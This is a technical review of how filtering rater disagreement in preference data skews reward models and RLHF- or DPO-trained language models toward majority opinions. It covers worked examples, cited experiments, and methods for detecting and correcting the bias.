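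This happens because a Bradley–Terry fit to a divided population depends on how much each answer wins or loses by. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar cite a proof that averaging over people's hidden differences amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. A Borda count can favor a compromise that narrowly loses to the majority's first choice. Unanimity filtering makes narrow losses count for more, which brings the result closer to simple majority rule. A developer who only meant to remove noise would have changed the voting rule by accident, though some people may think majority rule is fairer.

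### When filtering is harmless

Filtering need not bias what a model learns if one of the following holds:

- The developer drops pairs at random. The model has less data, but the data still represent the same prompts and preferences.
- The filter is label-free, every relevant kind of prompt keeps enough examples, and the reward model can represent how preferences differ between them.
- The dropped votes carry no information about preferences, and the filter identifies them without favoring either answer. Removing greetings would qualify, provided that the model learns how to greet people elsewhere.
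- The question has a right answer and the dissenting votes are mistakes. Removing them may make the reward model too confident, but it doesn't suppress anyone's values.
- One shared reward explains all the votes, every pair has the same number of raters, and the developer needs only the ranking. A unanimity filter then changes only the scale.

Even when some votes are noise, some methods of removing them can bias what is learned. Suppose a fifth of the votes on a question are coin tosses and 90% of the rest favor A. Observed support for A is then 82%, which understates the real majority. Using votes on unrelated prompts to identify and remove the coin-tossers would restore the figure to 90%, assuming their real preferences are no different from anyone else's. Keeping only the pairs on which three raters agree would raise it to 99%, because this removes most of the sincere dissent along with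 the noise.

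## Does the trained model drift toward the majority view?

A filter changes the labels and, through them, the reward, but users see only the policy's answers. In theory, the formula for the ideal policy gives the size of the reward's effect on those answers. In the earlier example, a randomly chosen rater prefers A on contested prompts 74% of the time. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer and β is 1, the policy's odds equal the raters' odds, so it also gives A 74% of the time. A three-rater unanimity filter triples the reward gap, which has the same effect as dividing β by three, and the policy then gives A 95.8% of the time.

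When β is small, the filter adds much less to the drift. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy gives B only about once in 35,000 answers even if the developer keeps every vote, so filtering can barely reduce B's share further. A filter can still do harm at that setting by changing which answer ranks first, as in the safety-warnings example.

### Collapse without a filter

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for training that leads a model to virtually disregard minority preferences. This can happen even when the reward model represents everyone's votes perfectly. They show that the policy reproduces the raters' split only if β is 1 and the starting model gives both answers equal probability. If β is 1 but the starting model favors one answer, the policy's odds are the starting odds multiplied by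 the raters' odds.

The table applies this to the same contested prompts, on which 74% of votes favor A.

| Starting model's chance of giving A | Policy trained on all votes | Policy trained after the unanimity filter |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% | 95.8% |
| 90% | 96.2% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 24% | 72% |

Filtering can sometimes make a policy more representative. In the bottom row, it brings the policy closer to the raters' actual split because exaggerating the majority offsets the starting model's lean toward the minority answer. This would be a poor way to correct a starting model, since it works only where the two errors happen to cancel.

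Starting models often seem to favor one answer strongly. Xiao and colleagues sampled two answers to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B, and calculated how much more likely each model was to write one than the other. For most prompts, the starting model put nearly all the probability on one of the two, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect length is partly responsible, since each added word lowers a text's probability.

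That explanation also limits what the measurement shows. A model can object to hitting a dog in many wordings, and the probability that it objects is the sum of their probabilities. A particular objection may be far less likely than a particular list of punishments simply because it is longer, even if the model objects most of the time.

To prevent collapse, Xiao and colleagues replace the usual penalty with one that favors varied answers, which in theory makes the policy match the reward model's preferences exactly. A practical version reduced the mismatch by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B. However, the policy is matched to whatever the reward model has learned, so if a unanimity filter has led the reward model to estimate that 95.8% of people prefer A, a perfectly matched policy would give A 95.8% of the time.

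The experiments also do not test the effect of β. Xiao and colleagues divided the reward by β before measuring the mismatch, so a policy that amplified the raters' preferences because β was small would still have counted as a perfect match.

### Does preference training change a model's views at all?

All of this assumes that preference training determines how a model answers contested questions. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found in *Value Drifts* that supervised fine-tuning often matters more. In this stage, which usually comes before preference training, a model learns to imitate example answers. The team fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models and tested them throughout training on 550 questions about 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

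Fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly. When a small Llama model was fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak within the first tenth of training. The same model became more supportive of immigration when trained on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset. According to the paper, later preference training on UltraFeedback and an Anthropic dataset changed the models' stances little with any of the three algorithms tested.

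The word "little" understates some of the results. On UltraFeedback, training with PPO, the reinforcement learning method common in RLHF, raised the probability of a supportive stance on climate change by 0.20. SimPO, a relative of DPO, raised it by 0.27, while DPO raised it by only 0.01. The probability of a neutral answer fell by 0.05 to 0.24 in all nine combinations of three topics and three algorithms. These changes are mostly smaller than the largest effects of fine-tuning, but a user who asked about climate change could notice them.

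Bhatia and colleagues attribute the limited movement to the data. In both datasets, the preferred and rejected answers usually take similar stances and differ in length, tone or style. This fits the finding by Zhang, Milli and colleagues that sets of sampled answers rarely include a traditional one.

To test what happens when the answers do differ, the team had a model write one supportive and one opposed answer to each of 9,453 prompts. In one version of the dataset, the supportive answer was always labeled as preferred, and in the other, the opposed answer was. PPO still barely changed the small Llama model's stance on immigration. DPO made the model much more supportive when trained on the first version, with a change of 0.53, but the second version moved it only part of the way toward opposition. DPO therefore strengthened a view the model already leaned toward more easily than it instilled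 a new one.

A unanimity filter leaves one-sided labels like these on a question that divides people. The experiment shows that such labels can strongly affect a model's stance under DPO. It doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the labels being one-sided, because no version of the dataset had split labels, such as 74% for one side and 26% for the other.

The results also suggest that filtering could affect a model's values in another way. If few comparisons involve a difference in stance, and raters split on those more than on others, a unanimity filter will remove much of what little evidence the data contain about values. The model would then largely keep the stances it learned from whoever wrote the fine-tuning answers, which may not be those of most raters. Those stances can differ between datasets. Bhatia and colleagues estimate that 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat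 are neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca are supportive.

### Selection can change refusals

Developers also select the examples for fine-tuning. In *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model on different selections from the same pool of about 300,000 example answers. Each selection contained a tenth of the pool's text, so every model trained on the same amount. One rule favored answers that were hard for the model to predict, another favored answers with high quality scores, and a third selected answers at random.

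| Selection rule | Task score | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Sycophancy errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| Hard to predict | 70.8 | 76.9% | 11.3% | 28.5% |
| High quality | 71.6 | 85.1% | 14.4% | 26.8% |

The two deliberate rules produced models that scored within a point of each other on ordinary tasks, but one model refused 8 percentage points more of the harmful requests, a difference that a developer who looked only at the task scores would have missed.

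Because the amount of text was the same, this is some of the best evidence that the choice of examples can shift a model's refusals. However, the models trained on example answers rather than preference comparisons, and none of the selection rules is a typical uncertainty filter. The rule that favors hard examples is close to the opposite of Selective DPO, which drops them, but nobody has shown that dropping them has the opposite effect of making a model refuse more harmful requests.

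The direction of the drift is hard to predict, even from the selected data. Zeng and colleagues say that it follows from which traits a selection rule over-represents. The results for the quality rule fit this explanation, since it selected 47% more answers with signs of refusal than the pool average, and the model trained on them refused more. But the rule for hard examples also selected 25% more such answers than the pool average, and the resulting model refused fewer harmful requests than the one trained on a random selection.

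The paper also defines an overall drift score in units of the normal variation between repeated runs, and reports a score of 0.42 for the rule that favors hard examples. Taken literally, the whole change would be smaller than the difference between two ordinary runs. Either the score uses another scale or the differences in the table are less certain than they look.

### The closest experiment on rater disagreement

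Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of how handling disagreement affects a trained model, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and showed each person five answers to prompts about gender. The answers came from a model without safety training, which was sometimes told to answer, for example, as someone who believes in patriarchy. Participants rated each answer's toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness on five-point scales. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers, with about three people rating each answer.

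The team built five training sets from the toxicity ratings, each handling disagreement differently. They used DPO to train seven models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on each set. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1. The table shows the average fall in toxicity after training. The figure of 260 is an estimate from the overall rate of disagreement.

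| Treatment of disagreement | Toxicity labels available | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| Take one rater at random | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Keep only answers with full consensus | About 260 | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about six times as much as keeping only the answers all raters agreed on. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters contains meaningful information and that filtering for consensus suppresses minority perspectives.

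The labels column suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the consensus rule left less training data. Raters gave different scores in 85.3% of cases, so the rule could keep only about 15% of the answers. The loss may have been even greater in training, because DPO needs pairs of a better and a worse answer. If both had to pass the consensus test independently, only about 2% of the possible pairs would remain. The supplement says the rule "results in fewer examples" but doesn't mention any attempt to match training set sizes. The team did equalize the number of ratings in a separate experiment on demographic groups.

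Most of the gap between 0.242 and 0.039 could therefore come from having too little data. This study has no random subset of the same size for comparison, and neither do most of the studies in which filtering raised scores.

Dataset size can't explain every difference in the table. Averaging, majority voting and choosing one rater at random all give one label per answer, yet averaging reduced toxicity by about 0.07 more than majority voting. This supports the idea that dissenting ratings contain useful information, because one person's strong disagreement changes an average but not a majority label.

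However, majority voting was at an unusual disadvantage here. Three people using a five-point scale will often pick three different scores, and Ali and colleagues broke ties at random. Many of the "majority" labels must have been one rater's score chosen by chance, which would explain why majority voting barely beat random selection. Ties would be far less common if raters chose between two answers.

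Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of dropping uncertain labels. The team simplified the ratings to three categories (agree, neutral and disagree), then removed the neutral ratings to make a two-category version. Toxicity fell by 0.225 with the neutral ratings and by 0.198 without them. The smaller set again did worse, but the difference was statistically marginal, so filtering out weak opinions may do little harm by this measure.

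### Why toxicity can't stand in for minority views

Even with matched sizes, lower toxicity wouldn't show that a model represents dissenting raters better. In Ali and colleagues' data, men tended to rate the same answers as less toxic than women did, with odds about 18% lower. Raters can dissent by finding an answer acceptable as well as by finding it offensive, so a model that took more account of permissive dissenters might score worse on toxicity.

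The people an answer describes may not prefer the version that sounds least toxic. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. A model trained to satisfy outsiders could avoid language that group members consider harmless, and its toxicity score would improve if the score reflected the outsiders' standard.

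To check the scorer, GPT-4o-mini, two experts rated only 50 answers. They agreed with it 85% of the time, averaged over toxicity and emotional awareness.

Ali and colleagues' experiment on demographic groups gives better evidence about whose preferences a model learns. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings gave answers that scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those from models trained on the same number of men's ratings. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'.

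So changing who supplies the labels changes the model slightly. These comparisons replaced all of one group's ratings with another's. A filter that removes only some of a group's votes would presumably change these scores less, unless the removed votes were unusually distinctive.

### Does keeping every vote prevent the tilt?

Models can favor common opinions even when nobody filters the data. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) studied models that predict each rater's own answers instead of a single shared label. Predictions were better for raters who agreed more with others, and having more training labels from a rater didn't significantly improve the predictions for that rater. The paper interprets this as a bias toward people with popular opinions.

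Careless raters could produce the same correlation. Someone who clicks at random will often disagree with the other raters, and even a fair model can't predict their answers. Separating these raters from people with unpopular but stable views would again require asking each rater the same questions more than once.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts that raters labeled as hateful, offensive or neither. It compared a standard classifier with two that retain more of the disagreement. One learned from soft labels, which record how the votes were divided, and the other had a separate output for each rater. On posts where raters disagreed, all three models matched the majority in about 70% of their predictions and matched any minority rater in only 30%. Soft labels did not significantly improve the results for any type of disagreement.

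The 70% figure may be less worrying than it sounds. If raters split two to one, a model that sided with the minority a third of the time would closely match that split. The more useful result is that the separate outputs did not help minority views reach the final prediction. The model averaged those outputs, which can hide a minority view even if one of them has learned it. Developers who keep every vote can also lose the minority view if the policy always gives its top-scoring answer.

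### Evidence from other kinds of machine learning

No published experiment seems to have measured whose views a model expresses after training on human preference comparisons cut by an uncertainty filter, compared with a random cut of the same size. The individual votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 show that filters can remove sincere disagreement, and the algebra shows how a label-dependent filter distorts the reward. It is still an inference that this makes a real language model's answers less representative. Researchers in two other areas of machine learning have tested related questions.

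In selective classification, a model declines to answer when it is unsure. Jones and colleagues (2020) show in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that this can widen the accuracy gap between groups. Declining uncertain cases usually raises accuracy on the remaining ones, because uncertain predictions are more often wrong. But it can lower accuracy for a group on which the model tends to be confident when wrong and unsure when right.

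Suppose the model is right in 50 of 100 cases from such a group, and 30 of those correct predictions are among its 40 least confident. If it withholds those 40, it is right in only 20 of the remaining 60, so its accuracy falls from 50% to 33%. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) adds that uncertainty tends to be concentrated in under-represented groups, so these groups also lose more predictions than others.

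According to *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey summarizing work by Jones and colleagues, a model's accuracy when it never abstains strongly indicates how large the disparity will become. A reward model used as a filter could likewise do the most damage to groups whose votes it already predicts badly.

Data pruning is a closer comparison, because it removes examples before training. *DRoP* (2024) tested existing pruning methods on image classifiers and measured how accuracy differed between classes. It then proposed keeping more examples from the classes that are difficult for the model, which substantially reduced the differences, even compared with training on the full dataset. Pruning can therefore help the hardest cases if the developer deliberately protects them, whereas a filter that removes hard comparisons leaves the model fewer of them to learn from.

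Pruning also works well when the labels really are wrong. *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025) added false labels to an image dataset and tested whether its pruning method removed them. When the method removed 10% of the data, nearly all the removed examples were mislabeled. Training on the pruned data gave higher accuracy than training on the full dataset until more than 70% had been removed. But the method keeps examples on which the model is uncertain, so this result doesn't support dropping examples because the model is uncertain about them.

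In both areas, researchers can check predictions against a correct label, so a group is worse off when the model makes more mistakes about it. A contested comparison has no correct label, so accuracy can't show whether a model has served both sides.

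## How can the bias be detected?

Developers can look for the bias by comparing the filtered data, and the model trained on them, with the votes raters would have given without the filter. Counting what the filter removed takes the least work, while training extra models or recruiting raters group by group takes the most. All of these checks need information from outside the data the filter kept.

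### Why the kept data are not enough

In the earlier 1,000-prompt example, 95.8% of the labels that survive on contested prompts favor A, although only 74% of raters' votes do. If 95.8% of votes really favored A, a filter that dropped pairs at random would leave the same labels. Nobody could tell from those labels which case produced them, and collecting more pairs through the same filter wouldn't help.

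*Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) proves a general version of this. If only one variable has missing values, no test on the observed data can show whether they are missing at random (MAR). The paper gives the example of an income survey that the very rich and the very poor are reluctant to answer, where even infinitely many responses would not give the true distribution of incomes. If two or more variables have missing values, an analyst can check whether the values of one are related to the gaps in another. This check can refute MAR but never confirm it. It is seldom possible with preference data, because a filter that drops a pair usually removes all its labels at once.

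If a dataset includes all three votes on each pair and raters voted independently, 95.8% support for A should produce split votes on about 12% of the pairs. A large dataset with no split votes has almost certainly been through a unanimity filter. This check is impossible if the dataset has only one label per pair.

The more reliable solution is to recover some of the missing values. *An integrated approach to test for missing not at random* (Noonan, Adediran and colleagues, 2022) describes doing this by following up people who didn't respond, for example by phone. Researchers then fit a logistic regression that uses each person's recorded traits and the value itself to predict whether the value was originally missing. If the value helps to predict its own absence after accounting for the recorded traits, the data are missing not at random (MNAR).

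With preference data, the regression could use a vote's topic and whether the rater preferred a refusal to predict whether the filter dropped that vote. Noonan and colleagues warn that a small random follow-up sample may be spread too thinly to detect anything. They show that researchers can concentrate on one region of the data, such as safety prompts, as long as they sample randomly within it.

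### Counting what the filter removed

A team that ran its own filter can start by examining the votes it dropped. A retention table lists the share of votes or pairs the filter kept, broken down by topic, language, rater group and which side the rater chose.

The breakdown by side is the most informative. In the 1,000-prompt example, the filter keeps 55% of the votes for A on contested prompts and 7% of the votes for B. The ratio of these rates, about 8, is the factor by which the filter multiplies the odds of A. To combine many pairs, the sides need a consistent meaning, such as refusing or complying, because "A" and "B" are only positions on a screen.

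*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) has tables like this for ten filters that developers use to select web pages for pretraining. The topics, occupations and locations come from the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites. One set of rules, which checks things like length and repetition, removed 19% of pages from legal sites and 47% from sites about women's fashion. It removed 16% of pages by counselors and 42% by jewelry designers. Removal rates varied much less by region, from 26% for Northern Europe to 31% for Eastern Asia.

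Breaking down retention rates by the wrong category can miss the bias. *PADMÉ* (2026) reports retention rates for synthetic preference pairs that had to pass an automated judge. The rates differed by no more than 4 percentage points across domains such as telecoms, but by 11 points across the qualities the pairs were meant to test, from 95% for friendliness to 84% for clarity.

These rates also understate how often the filter rejected pairs, because the pipeline tried again when a pair failed. It eventually filled 96% of the slots for pairs with a wide gap in quality and 84% of those for pairs with a narrow gap. But it needed 1.38 attempts per successful wide-gap pair and 1.90 per successful narrow-gap pair, so the judge passed only about 72% and 53% of attempts. A developer who regenerates rejected pairs should therefore count attempts.

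Some cells will be too small to interpret. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) searched the prompts in three public preference datasets for grammatical features of African American English and Singlish, and found them in 0.6–0.8% of prompts. A dataset of 10,000 pairs would contain about 60 to 80 such prompts. If a filter kept half of them, the margin of error on the retention rate would be at least 11 percentage points, and splitting the prompts by side would increase it.

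A retention table also can't show whether the filter was wrong to remove something. When Lucy and colleagues read random pages from heavily filtered topics, the low-scoring ones often listed product names and specifications. A filter may likewise remove more of one group's votes because those raters were careless, so someone has to read a sample of what it removed.

### Asking new raters about kept pairs

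If the dropped votes weren't saved, a developer can show a sample of the kept pairs to new raters who haven't seen the original labels. The new votes should divide in about the same proportions as the old ones if the filter ignored the labels, but will be less one-sided if it selected on them. In the 1,000-prompt example, new raters would choose A on 74% of the contested pairs, while 95.8% of the kept labels favor A.

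With one new vote on each of 200 contested pairs, the margin of error is about 6 points, so a gap of 22 points would be easy to detect, and even 50 pairs would be enough. A weaker filter would be harder to detect. In the same example, if the filter removed only ten of the 20 minority raters in every 100, A would get 73 of the remaining 90 votes, or 81%, and 200 pairs would be only just enough to detect the difference from 74%.

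The sample needs to focus on topics likely to be contested. Only about 5% of the kept pairs in the example are contested, so 200 pairs drawn from the whole dataset would include about ten of them. Pairs can be selected by the topic of their prompts, but selecting them by their labels would introduce a new selection effect. The new raters should also come from the same population as the original ones and see the same instructions, or differences between the two groups of raters could explain the gap.

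Liu and colleagues had people check the automated filtering behind Skywork-Reward-V2, including a comparison in which older reward models did the filtering. People agreed with 69–72% of the labels that the older models kept and with 57–61% of those they flipped.

New raters might agree with 60% of the flipped labels for two reasons. Perhaps 60% of the original labels were mistakes and the other 40% were right. Or perhaps people split 60 to 40 on every pair, so neither label is a mistake. Asking a second new rater about each pair would distinguish these cases. Two careful raters would always agree if each label were either right or wrong, but only 52% of the time if people split 60 to 40 on every pair. Asking the same rater some questions twice would show how much of the disagreement comes from carelessness.

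New votes on kept pairs provide no evidence about the pairs the filter dropped, so a label-free filter could delete every question about religion and still pass this test.

### Setting aside an unfiltered sample

To learn about the dropped pairs, a developer needs a random sample of comparisons that never go through the filter. This audit set should list each rater's vote separately, with a rater ID. It costs little if the developer sets it aside before filtering, but much more if raters have to label it later. If a tenth of prompts are contested, a random sample of 2,000 pairs will include about 200 with contested prompts.

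Validation data can't reveal the bias if they passed through the same filter as the training data. Suppose one reward model trained on filtered votes gives A a 95.8% chance of being preferred on contested pairs, and another trained on all votes gives it 74%. The table shows each model's average Bradley–Terry loss on those pairs, where lower is better.

| Reward model | Loss on filtered validation votes | Loss on unfiltered votes |
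|---|---|---|
| Trained on filtered votes | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Trained on all votes | 0.35 | 0.57 |

The wrong model scores better on the filtered validation set. Measuring accuracy on the unfiltered votes wouldn't reveal the problem either, because both models always predict A and are right 74% of the time. The developer has to compare the predicted probabilities with how people voted.

Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, measured how misleading the same practice can be for lenders. In their simulation, the estimated default rate among loans a model would approve was about 1.4% when the model was tested on previously approved applicants, but about 21% when it was tested on a representative sample of new applicants. They also had real data from the lender Monedo, which had approved some loans at random, giving them the equivalent of an unfiltered audit set.

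Statistical methods can sometimes estimate what an audit set would show. Kozodoi and colleagues compared several on the Monedo data by using them to estimate each model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random person who repays. Ignoring rejected applicants gave a typical error of 0.12, and reweighting the approved ones to resemble all applicants did no better. Their own method, which repeatedly fills in plausible outcomes for the rejected applicants and averages the results, reduced the error to 0.01.

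That method needs a reasonable guess about the missing outcomes. In simulations, even poor guesses gave better estimates than ignoring the rejected applicants. But if a developer used a reward model trained on filtered votes to guess the dropped ones, the guesses would share the filter's bias and probably make the model look better than it is.

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, consider a harder setting, in which past decisions determined which cases have labels and the model will also be used on a different population. They give more weight to labeled cases that resemble unlabeled ones and to those more common in the new population, and combine this weighting with a prediction of the model's loss. On hospital records, their estimates were closer to the true loss than those from methods that correct for only one of the two problems. A developer could use a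 similar approach to estimate how a reward model will perform on users' prompts, which often differ from the training prompts.

Their method assumes that labels are missing at random (MAR), and they note that the observed data can't confirm this. A label-dependent filter breaks this assumption by design, so the audit set is still necessary.

Some votes in an audit set will be careless, so a model that matches the vote shares exactly will have learned some of the resulting errors. A small difference from the audit set may therefore be an improvement.

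### Comparing the filter with random removal

None of these tests measures how much the filter changes the trained model's answers. In their study of a child-maltreatment hotline, De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest a first step that needs few resources. They trained one model to predict which calls staff would investigate and another, using only the investigated calls, to predict outcomes. When staff confidently set a call aside but the second model rated it high-risk, either the staff or the model had to be wrong. A developer could similarly train one reward model on all votes and another on only the kept votes, then read the pairs on which the two models differ most.

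The stronger test is to train the policy itself on the filtered data and compare it with two other policies, one trained on the full data and one trained after removing the same number of pairs at random. The consensus experiment by Ali and colleagues did not include the comparison with random removal.

*A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) shows why both comparisons are useful. It divided a training set into quarters by filter score and trained a model on each quarter to detect topics in students' feedback. On a scale where 1 is perfect, performance rose steadily from 0.29 for the lowest-scoring quarter to 0.41 for the highest. Since the quarters were the same size, this is good evidence that the score tracks useful examples. But training on the full dataset did slightly better, at 0.42, so even a good filter score does not guarantee that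 dropping low-scoring examples will help.

For preference data, a third comparison could show why a filter causes harm. The developer would remove as many pairs from each topic as the filter did, but pick them at random, and train a model on the rest. If this model differs from one trained after random removal that ignores topic, the changed mix of topics is responsible. If it differs from the model trained on the filtered data, the cause is which pairs or votes the filter removed within topics.

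The developer should repeat these comparisons at several thresholds, because a filter may remove mostly mistakes at 10% and many sincere votes at 50%. Three thresholds, three ways of removing data and three random seeds require 27 runs, plus three on the full dataset. A small model would need less compute, but Gao and colleagues found that the best threshold depends on model size, so the results may not carry over to a larger one.

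The test should measure how often each model gives each side's preferred answer to contested prompts and compare those rates with the votes in the audit set. A benchmark that accepts only one answer per prompt can give a model a higher score for the drift that the test is meant to detect. Measuring the reward model separately also helps, because a policy trained with a small β may nearly always give the majority's answer whether or not the developer filtered the data.

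### Testing each group separately

An average over all raters can hide a problem that affects only one group. Omar and colleagues showed this in simulations where a larger and a smaller group of raters held different views. An AI judge that followed the larger group usually passed their AltRA-Test, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the panel.

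Their DICES result shows the same problem with real raters. Four judges passed when the raters were pooled, but when Omar and colleagues divided the raters into 13 groups by age, education, gender and race, only one of the four, Google's Gemma-3-12B, passed in every group. The other three, Gemini-3.1-Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna), all failed with Latino raters, and Luna also failed in two more groups.

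The judges failed narrowly, and there were only 22 Latino raters. Even a suitable judge with a 98% chance of passing in each of 13 groups would fail in at least one about 23% of the time, if the results were independent. Three failures in the same group look less like chance, but all three judges were tested against the same 22 people, so the failures are not independent evidence. This result gives a developer reason to recruit more Latino raters and test again.

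The same approach works for a reward model, but it needs a baseline. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared reward models with the opinions of different social groups in PRISM and OpinionQA, a dataset based on opinion surveys. The models consistently matched some groups better than others. A gap between groups after filtering may therefore not come from the filter, so the developer has to check whether the gap is wider than it would be if the data were removed at random.

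Small groups are expensive to study because a random sample includes few of their members. In an experiment in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026), collecting politeness ratings at random on a limited budget produced only about nine from people aged 50 and over. Under the paper's method, more of the budget goes to groups whose ratings a language model predicts badly. This raised the number to about 12 and reduced the group's average error from 13.6 to 11.2 percentage points, but the average error across all age groups rose slightly, from 6.4 to 7.1 points.

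Using a language model to replace the missing raters worked badly. When GPT-5.2 rated how offensive comments were, its estimates for the over-50s were off by more than 24 points. The error was largest, at 28 points, when the researchers told it to answer as someone from that group.

Developers often don't know who the raters were. Seven of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues used don't identify the rater behind each label. Guessing is risky, which is partly why Lucy and colleagues left race and gender out of their tables. Developers also can't rely on looking for pairs with varied votes because, as Omar and colleagues point out, they can't tell a minority view from noise by the variety of votes alone.

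Even good demographic data can fail to reveal the bias when members of the same group disagree. Within the 13 DICES groups, agreement ranged from 0.14 to 0.25, compared with 0.20 for everyone, so people in the same group agreed at most slightly more than raters did overall. If a filter removes permissive votes from men and women at the same rate, a table by gender will look fair while the model becomes stricter. The breakdown by side, permissive or strict, would reveal this. If the dataset identifies raters, a developer can also group them by their votes on other prompts from before filtering.

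### When a vendor filters first

Many developers buy comparisons from a data vendor that has already removed some raters or votes. The developer's retention table then starts from the delivered data and omits the vendor's removals, and even an "unfiltered" audit set may lack the raters who were removed. Hiring new raters through the same vendor won't reveal the problem if they have to pass its screening.

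Kozodoi and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in lending. An analyst can account for a lender's documented rule for approving loans. But if staff also reject some applicants because of court judgments that aren't in the analyst's data, which outcomes are missing depends on something the analyst can't see. A vendor's undocumented quality checks have the same effect.

The best protection is to ask the vendor for every raw vote, including those from raters it removed, and the reason for each removal. If the vendor refuses, the developer can recruit part of the audit panel elsewhere and compare the votes. A difference would show that the choice of vendor matters, but not which panel's views are closer to those of the model's users.

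## Can missing-data methods correct the bias?

Missing-data methods can sometimes correct the bias. An analyst who knows exactly how a filter selected votes can often recover the original split. Otherwise, the analyst has to assume something about the missing votes or accept a range of possible splits.

The table shows what each method would estimate for the 100 contested prompts in the earlier 1,000-prompt example if the data were plentiful. Raters choose A 74% of the time on these prompts, but A has 95.8% of the labels that survive a three-rater unanimity filter.

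| Method | What it needs | Estimated support for A |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Nothing | 95.8% |
| Reversing the unanimity formula | Independent votes and the number of raters | 74% |
| Inverse propensity weighting | The chance of keeping a vote for each side | 74% |
| Doubly robust estimation, standard form | A filter that ignores the label | 95.8% |
| Selection model | A randomized threshold and bell-curve errors | About 65% |
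| Worst-case bounds | The number of dropped prompts | 41–98% |
| Worst-case bounds for a known rule | Also, the fact that every dropped panel was split | 60–79% |
| Instrumental variable | A randomized threshold whose effect is unrelated to preferences | 74% |
| Filling in labels by apparent consensus | Consensus that indicates the right answer | 98% |

### Reversing the unanimity formula

A unanimity filter with k raters multiplies the reward gap by k, so dividing by k should undo it. Among the surviving contested prompts, the odds of A are about 23 to 1, a log-odds of 3.14. With three raters, dividing by 3 gives a log-odds of 1.05, or odds of 2.85 to 1, which is a 74% probability of A.

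A developer can build this into training by replacing σ(gap) with σ(k × gap) in the Bradley–Terry loss and counting each kept pair once. If the dataset records how many raters judged each pair, the same change works for panels of different sizes. In the earlier example with three answers, the apparent gaps of 3, 5 and 6 didn't fit any single set of scores. Dividing them by their panel sizes of 3, 5 and 3 gives 1, 1 and 2, which do fit.

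Without those panel sizes, the correction is only approximate. If half the contested prompts had three raters and half had five, A would win 97.1% of the surviving prompts. Dividing the log-odds by 3 would give 76%, and dividing by the average panel size of 4 would give 71%.

Dependent votes cause larger errors. If all three raters on each prompt come from the same group, the filter raises support for A only to 80%, as the earlier section showed. Dividing the log-odds of that 80% by 3 gives an estimate of 61%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 80%.

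Pooling prompts with different levels of support also biases the corrected estimate. Suppose that 90% of raters prefer A on half of the contested prompts and 58% do on the other half, so that average support is still 74%. The correction returns 70% instead of 74% if the reward model can't distinguish the two kinds of prompts. If it can, the model can correct each kind separately and recover both percentages.

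The formula restores the balance of votes on a prompt but not the mix of prompts. In the example, contested prompts still make up 5.2% of the data instead of 10%. The corrected support can be used to fix the mix too, because it implies that the filter kept 0.74³ + 0.26³ = 42% of contested prompts. Counting each remaining contested prompt 2.4 times and each easy prompt 1.2 times restores the original shares. Correcting the mix would matter more than correcting the votes in the safety-warnings example, where the changed mix of prompts reversed the preference.

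Other filters need their own formulas. For example, the HelpSteer3-Preference rule, which keeps the three closest of up to five votes, does not multiply the gap by a fixed number.

### Weighting the surviving votes

Inverse propensity weighting counts each kept vote 1/e times, where e is the probability that the filter keeps it. On a contested prompt, a vote for A survives if both other raters also choose A, which happens with probability 0.74² = 0.548. A vote for B survives with probability 0.26² = 0.068. Of the 300 votes on contested prompts, 222 favor A and 78 favor B, and the filter keeps an average of 121.6 votes for A and 5.3 for B. Dividing these averages by 0.548 and 0.068 recovers the original 222 and 78.

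*Counterfactual Reciprocal Recommender Systems for User-to-User Matching* (2025) states that such weights produce the right average loss when the propensities are correct and every relevant case has some chance of being seen.

The first condition looks circular here, since 0.548 and 0.068 come from the 74% that the analyst is trying to find. A team that still has the dropped votes doesn't need weights, so the method is more useful to someone who never sees them. If a data vendor published its retention rates by topic and side, a buyer could use them to weight the data. An unfiltered audit sample could also supply the rates.

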